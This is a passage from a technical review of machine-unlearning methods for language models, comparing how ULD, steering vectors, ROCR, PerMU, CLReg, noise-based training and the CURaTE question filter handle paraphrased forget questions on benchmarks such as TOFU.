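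In ULD, an assistant model that learned only the original wording would recreate template overfitting. Ji and colleagues say the assistant needs paraphrased training text to recognise other forms of the forget set. This fits experiments by Wu and colleagues, in which models that learned facts from three descriptions instead of one recalled them better in new wording. The paraphrases in ULD improve ordinary learning, where their effect is better understood than in gradient ascent.

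ULD lost no model utility on TOFU, while competing methods lost 17% on average to reach similar forget quality. It also took less than a third of the training time of the most competitive method. These results don't show how much rephrasing helped, because ULD also differs from its competitors in its reversed training goals, its small assistant and its optional use of false statements about the forgotten subjects. The false statements train the assistant to favour only the correct facts, so that subtracting its outputs doesn't also suppress the wrong answers.

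### Steering with a paraphrased corpus

In one case, replacing the original text with paraphrases made unlearning weaker. Turani and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged and alter its activations while it answers. They first run the forget set through the model and average the activations into *steering vectors*, which represent the content to suppress. When a new question is similar enough in meaning to the forget set, the method turns the model's activations away from the relevant vectors.

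One experiment tested paraphrases on forget01 with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. With steering vectors derived from the original text, the method performed equally well on original and paraphrased test questions. With vectors derived from a paraphrased version of the forget set, the method still worked, but the effect was weaker on both kinds of question at every steering strength.

The method uses a separate sentence-embedding model to recognise the question, and that model already places paraphrases close together. But the vectors come from the target model's own activations, and Turani and colleagues conclude that these vectors depend on the text used to produce them. The target model had memorised the original text, so that text may trigger recall of the facts more strongly than a paraphrase can.

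The scoring may also favour the original text. The measure of forgetting combines four scores, two of which measure how much of the recorded answer the model reproduces, and vectors computed from that exact answer have an advantage on both. The experiment replaced the original text with paraphrases, so it does not show that adding paraphrases to the original would hurt. It shows that unfamiliar wording does not always work better than the original, though it often did for gradient ascent.

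### Extra text or extra training?

Adding paraphrases makes the forget set larger, so the model receives more updates if the number of passes stays the same. With a batch size of 32, doubling forget01 from 40 statements to 80 raises the number of updates per pass from two to three, and doubling forget10 raises it from 13 to 25. Singh and colleagues' 60-pass runs suggest that longer training can reduce leakage even without paraphrases.

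Extra updates don't fully explain BiForget's results. More steps of plain gradient ascent should do more damage, yet model utility rose slightly on the two larger splits. The effect of extra updates is harder to predict for methods with a retain loss. GradDiff typically draws one retain example for each forget example, so a larger forget set also means more training on retained answers. Utility may then be stable because of this extra training, not because the paraphrases are harmless.

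In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, giving task vectors more descriptions to train on also meant more training. Every task-vector run on Eval-DU+ used 20 passes, so the 100 target facts took about 140 updates with one description each and about 380 with three. Going from one new description to three raised the area by 0.05 to 0.07 for task vectors, but by only 0.01 to 0.04 for gradient ascent, which used the same range of steps in both cases. The two methods differ in other ways too, but the gains were larger where adding text also added training.

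| Experiment | Original text | New text per fact | Number of updates | New wording in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Kept | One version per round | Not reported | One paraphrased answer |
| Yoon and colleagues | Answers kept, questions unclear | Reworded questions | Compared by step | None, if the original questions were kept |
| Wu and colleagues, gradient ascent | Replaced | One or three descriptions | Same range | Unseen paraphrases |
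| Wu and colleagues, task vectors | Replaced | One or three descriptions | More with three | Unseen paraphrases |
| Turani and colleagues | Replaced | A paraphrased forget set | No training | Paraphrased questions |

Paraphrases can also change the content of the forget set. If BiForget's target model adds details about an author when it rephrases a statement, the TOFU score could improve because the forget set covers more facts rather than because the wording is more varied.

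Hyperparameters that suit 40 statements may not suit 80, so using the same ones for both forget sets can favour either set. A fair comparison would tune them separately for each set, with the same number of trials, and choose them using questions that aren't in the final test.

### A comparison that isolates the wording

TOFU's forget10 split would allow a test that separates wording from the amount of training. Each of its 400 question-answer pairs could occupy four places in the forget set:

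| Forget set | Copies of the original | Paraphrases | Examples per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 4 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Mixed | 1 | 3 | 1,600 |
| Replaced | 0 | 4 | 1,600 |

With a batch size of 32, every version would take 50 updates per pass and use the same retain examples in the same order. Comparing the mixed and repeated sets would show whether adding paraphrases helps more than training longer on the original text. Comparing the mixed and replaced sets would show whether the method still requires the memorised wording. Further runs could reword only the questions or only the answers, since Yoon and colleagues changed one and BiForget's published example suggests that it may change mainly the other.

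The test would need new questions from a different writer, with several sentence structures for each fact. Before unlearning, the researchers would ask the starting model these questions and exclude any facts it could not recall in the new wording. The retain model would answer the remaining questions to show how many correct answers come from guessing. Worst-case scoring would show whether any version of a question still elicited the fact.

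The researchers would also need syntactic controls, which are questions about retained authors that use the same sentence forms as the questions about forgotten authors. Some should use TOFU's original forms and others the forms that the paraphrases introduced. If the paraphrases often end in "do you know who they are?", unlearning might teach the model to fail on any question with that ending. The opening-words test should also include retained authors. A model that gives neither forgotten nor retained names after the opening has lost a general ability rather than selectively forgotten anyone.

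Final scores alone could mislead, because the method may act faster on one forget set than on the other. Measuring leakage and retained knowledge throughout training, as Wu and colleagues do, would allow a comparison at points where both sets have damaged retained knowledge equally. If the model trained on the mixed set then leaked less on new questions than the model trained on the repeated set, while both did equally well on the original questions and the syntactic controls, the varied wording would be the likely cause. If both models leaked equally, extra training would better explain the earlier gains.

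A larger split also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose 30% of facts leaked after training on the repeated set and 20% after training on the mixed set. If the results were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 3 percentage points with 400 questions and nearly 10 with the 40 questions of forget01. The real uncertainty could be larger, because the 400 questions concern only 20 authors. Repeating the comparison from several separately trained starting models would show how much of any difference came from how one model happened to learn those authors.

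## Methods that target meaning without listing paraphrases

The main objection to adding paraphrases to a forget set is that nobody can list every way to express a fact. Wang and colleagues call it impractical to write all the versions, and Ye and colleagues point out that someone trying to extract a fact can keep inventing new forms of question. They conclude that unlearning should act on what those forms have in common.

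The list of paraphrases may not need to be complete, since training on some wordings could also make the model forget the fact in other wordings. There is some evidence for this. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, unlearning with a single new description often improved forgetting on unseen paraphrases, and some methods trained on one wording left almost nothing to recover with reworded questions.

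The objection is stronger when the kind of question changes. When Peleg and colleagues trained on many variants of direct questions, half the methods left models that still revealed most of the facts when asked reverse or indirect questions. Unlearning with a sample of wordings does not reliably extend to kinds of question missing from the sample.

### Redirecting a name

Ye and colleagues propose ROCR, or rank-one concept redirection. When a language model reads a name, its early layers gather information about the subject at the name's last token, and later layers use it to recall facts. ROCR edits one early layer so that the model mistakes the subject for another. To redirect Stephen King to Donald Trump, it takes three steps:

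1. Run five sentences containing "Stephen King" through the model and average the activations inside the chosen layer at the name's last token. The resulting vector, $k$, identifies the subject.
2. Average the layer's output at the last token of each name. The difference between the two averages, $R$, is the shift that turns King's representation into Trump's.
3. Change the layer's weights so that they add $R$ when $k$ appears and leave other inputs alone. Activations from 100,000 Wikipedia entries stand in for the other inputs.

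The published formula for the change in weights simplifies to:

$$\Delta W = \frac{R\,k^\top P}{1 + k^\top P k}$$

The matrix $P$ removes every direction that the Wikipedia activations occupy, so the edit has no effect on those activations. For King, the output moves by $R$ times $s/(1+s)$, where $s = k^\top P k$ measures how much of $k$ remains after the removal. The output moves 90% of the way if $s$ is 9, but only a third of the way if King's activation is much like those of ordinary text and $s$ is 0.5. The edit involves no training and takes 21 seconds, compared with up to 40 minutes for DPO.

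The table below shows how much ROCR reduced the probability of the correct answer for Llama-3-8B on ORT, the four-format benchmark. The last two columns give the reduction on the forget set minus the reduction on the retain set.

| Format | ROCR, forget set | ROCR, retain set | ROCR, difference | Gradient ascent, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 71% | 3% | 68 points | 34 points |
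| Fill in the blank | 60% | 8% | 52 | 28 |
| Multiple choice | 24% | 3% | 21 | 12 |
| Answer spelled out | 29% | 2% | 27 | 10 |

ROCR was more selective than gradient ascent in every format, but its effect was much weaker on multiple-choice items than on fill-in-the-blank items about the same facts. After the edit, the model gave the correct letter an average probability of 54%, about twice the 25% expected from guessing.

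The edited model also produces false statements about the person. When asked for the title of King's first published novel, it gave Trump's book "The Art of the Deal". Nothing would lead a model that had never learned about King to confuse the two, and someone who asks for their data to be erased may object to having another person's life attached to their name. Ye and colleagues also tried redirecting the name to random noise, which avoids attaching another person's life to it but suppresses the facts slightly less.

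### Training with a blurred name

PerMU, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, also targets the subject. They observed that after gradient ascent, the first token of the correct answer still rose towards the top of the model's ranking in the middle layers. PerMU therefore interferes with the name before the first layer. For each forget question, it takes these steps:

1. Find the tokens that name the subject and add random noise to their embeddings.
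2. Run the original and the noisy question through the model to get two sets of next-token probabilities.
3. Subtract a fraction $C$ of the original probabilities from the noisy ones. The default for $C$ is 0.1.
4. Train the model to produce the resulting values when it reads the original question.

Suppose the correct genre has a probability of 0.90 after the original question and 0.12 after the noisy one. Its training target is 0.12 − 0.09 = 0.03. A common word with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.30 has a target of 0.298, so the model can still write a fluent sentence.

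If the noisy probability is less than a tenth of the original, the target is negative. The published loss then pushes the token's probability down without limit, as gradient ascent does. This may be why a larger $C$ does more damage. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, raising $C$ from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the answer probability on rephrased forget01 questions from 0.23 to 0.03, but also lowered model utility from 0.50 to 0.40.

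With the default setting on Llama-2-7B, PerMU lowered the answer probability on rephrased questions about the two forget01 authors to 0.15, the same as the retain model's. For the twenty forget10 authors, PerMU lowered it only to 0.38, compared with 0.12 for the retain model. ULD, which subtracts an assistant model's scores, lowered it to 0.41.

Wang and colleagues also used ZsRE, a dataset of short facts, to test questions that go beyond rewording. The table gives the probability of the correct answer on Llama-2-7B.

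| Change to the question | Retain model | Gradient ascent | PerMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation reversed | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Another name for the subject | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| One further step of reasoning | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

PerMU had almost no advantage over gradient ascent when the question used another name for the same subject, such as "Charles Philip Arthur George" for Prince Charles. PerMU seems to link forgetting to the tokens of a name more than to the person.

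Questions that leave out the name are also a problem for ROCR. The question "Which writer was born in Baku on February 14, 1960?" does not contain "Anara Yusifova", so ROCR has nothing to redirect before the model begins its answer. The published examples of ROCR all name the person in the question.

### Pulling paraphrases together

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, use paraphrases without applying the forget loss to them. Their method, CLReg, adds a term to an existing unlearning loss. The term rewards the model for representing a forget question and its paraphrase alike, and for representing the forget question and retained examples differently. For a forget question $f$, its paraphrase $f^+$ and a retained example $r$, the term is:

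$$\ell = -2\tau \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{s(f,f^+) - s(f,r)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity between two representations, σ is the function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to a difference in similarity. If τ is 0.5 and the question has a similarity of 0.9 to its paraphrase and 0.8 to the retained example, the loss is 0.60. Lowering the second similarity to 0.2 reduces the loss to 0.22, so the loss can fall without the paraphrases moving any closer together.

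For TOFU, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote five paraphrases of each forget question before training, and each training step uses one of the five at random. Generating the paraphrases took one offline run, so the effort of writing them is a weak argument against using them.

If a question and its paraphrases share a representation, suppressing the answer to one might suppress it for all. Tang and Khanna do not test this directly, because they report TOFU's standard scores, which are based on questions worded as they were in training. On the 8-billion-parameter model, adding CLReg to SimNPO raised forget quality from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.002. Of the ten combinations of method and model size, only GradDiff on a 3-billion-parameter model passed the usual threshold of 0.05, scoring 0.52.

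The gains may not come from the paraphrases. MUSE, the benchmark of news articles and books, supplies no paraphrases, so Tang and Khanna compared each passage with itself after randomly switching off different parts of its representation. CLReg still improved their combined score for forgetting and retention, from 0.46 to 0.57 for SimNPO on news.

Another experiment suggests that separating the representations helps on its own. Tang and Khanna first trained a TOFU model with CLReg and a retain loss but no forget loss. Extraction strength fell from 0.89 to 0.43, while model utility fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. They then ran ordinary SimNPO from that point and got a combined score of 0.77, compared with 0.73 for SimNPO alone with the same total number of passes.

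At CLReg's default strength, many answers to forget questions became repetitive. The most frequent four-word sequence made up 47% of the output on average, compared with 6% without CLReg. At 0.3 times the default strength, it made up 8%, and most of the gain in the combined score remained. CLReg also slowed relearning from 40 of the forgotten examples, but after 64 steps the models with and without it had relearned a similar amount.

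### Adding noise around a statement

In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the group that developed BiForget) began with noise and later added paraphrases. They took questions and answers from a dataset of harmful requests, such as how to sabotage a neighbour's car, and tested each target with 50 paraphrased pairs. When they unlearned only the target, the models' answers to the paraphrased questions usually still overlapped more with the recorded answers than they had before the models learned the material. This happened whether or not the paraphrased pairs had been in the training data.

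One method adds random noise to a layer's output during training on the forget loss, so that the loss acts on a region around the statement instead of a single point. With noise alone, the results depended heavily on the noise's strength, and the model could often still answer similar questions. One likely reason is that a paraphrase can completely change a sentence's length and word order, which is a much larger change than a small random shift.

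Xu, Zhang and colleagues therefore used weaker noise and applied the forget loss to several paraphrases as well as the target. Most versions also had a term that kept the model's predictions on other data close to the original model's. On Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the overlap on similar questions fell almost to its level before the models learned the material, and general performance changed little.

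The main experiments compare this combination with noise alone and with the unmodified methods, but not with paraphrases alone, so the paraphrases could account for the whole improvement. The method description also does not make clear whether the training paraphrases were separate from the 50 test pairs.

### Filtering questions by meaning

A filter can refuse any question that resembles a removal request without changing the model's weights. Bae, Lee and Yang (2026), in *CURaTE*, train a sentence-embedding model for this purpose before any requests arrive. For each question in a public dataset, a language model writes a paraphrase and a look-alike with a different meaning, then a look-alike of the paraphrase. For "Who wrote Carrie?", the paraphrase might be "Who is the author of Carrie?" and the look-alike "Who directed Carrie?" Training moves the embeddings of paraphrases closer together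 and pushes those of look-alikes away until they are a set distance apart.

Once deployed, the system embeds and stores each forget request. It compares every incoming question with the stored requests and refuses to answer if the highest similarity reaches a threshold. In one test, processing a batch of requests took 0.04 seconds, while methods that retrain the weights took at least about three minutes.

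Bae and colleagues tested the filter on paraphrased forget questions. On TOFU, it reduced the ROUGE score on these questions from 0.51 to 0.04 after three rounds of requests. The score on retained authors fell from 0.97 to 0.96, and the score on look-alike questions was almost unchanged. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the look-alike score fell from 0.70 to 0.59, so the filter was probably refusing some harmless questions.

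The filter already had most of its ability to catch paraphrases before this special training. Across four benchmarks, the original embedding model caught 94% of the questions it should have refused, and the specially trained one caught 93%. Training mainly reduced false alarms, raising the share of refusals that were correct from 78% to 90%. When Bae and colleagues replaced the look-alikes with unrelated questions, that share fell to 58%.

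Detectors can overfit to wording too. O3, an earlier method, combines extra trained weights with a detector that learns from the forget set. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, O3 cut accuracy on the original forget questions to between 5% and 21%, but Bae and colleagues found that it did not generalise to paraphrases.

A 7% miss rate matters more under worst-case scoring, where one missed paraphrase is enough to reveal a fact. Every missed question reaches a model that still has the fact, as does every question from someone with a copy of the weights.

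CURaTE also checks only the question. A request for a short biography of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti might not resemble any stored question about his birthplace or his father's job closely enough to trigger the filter, but the answer could include both. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully tested deliberate attempts to bypass the filter.

### One statement or a whole subject

Three of the five methods use paraphrases at some stage, and the methods also differ in how narrow a request they can target:

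| Method | Use of paraphrases | What it targets |
|---|---|---|
| ROCR | None | A named subject |
| PerMU | None | Listed questions, through the subject's name |
| CLReg | Five per question on TOFU, none on MUSE | The forget set as a group |
| Noise around a statement | Several per target | A question and its answer |
| CURaTE | Before deployment, on unrelated questions | A stored question |

ROCR needs no paraphrases because it removes far more than one statement. Someone may want a model to forget Stephen King's year of birth but retain the fact that he wrote "Carrie", and redirecting his name affects both. In the sentence "Stephen King was born in", the model processes "King" before "was born", so its state at "King" cannot depend on which fact the sentence is about. A question that begins "When was" gives an earlier clue, but ROCR averages over several sentences and applies the same shift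 whenever the name appears. ORT does not expose this problem because its targets are whole people.

PerMU trains on particular questions, so it could in principle be more selective. But the noise hides who the question is about, so the model may learn to treat the name as unfamiliar in other questions too. TOFU cannot test for this because its forgetting tasks cover whole authors. CLReg has a related difficulty when the forget set contains an author's birth date and the retain set contains the same author's awards, because it has to push apart two questions that share a name.

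CURaTE is better suited to single statements, because its look-alike training teaches it to tell similar questions apart. It can store a question about King's birth and still allow one about his novels. Bae and colleagues also tested it on RETURN, a benchmark in which 30 real people each ask for only some of their details to be forgotten. Over ten rounds of requests, the filter blocked most of the targeted details with almost no loss on the data to be kept. It can be this selective because it only has to decide whether to answer, while the other methods have to change how the model represents or recalls the fact.
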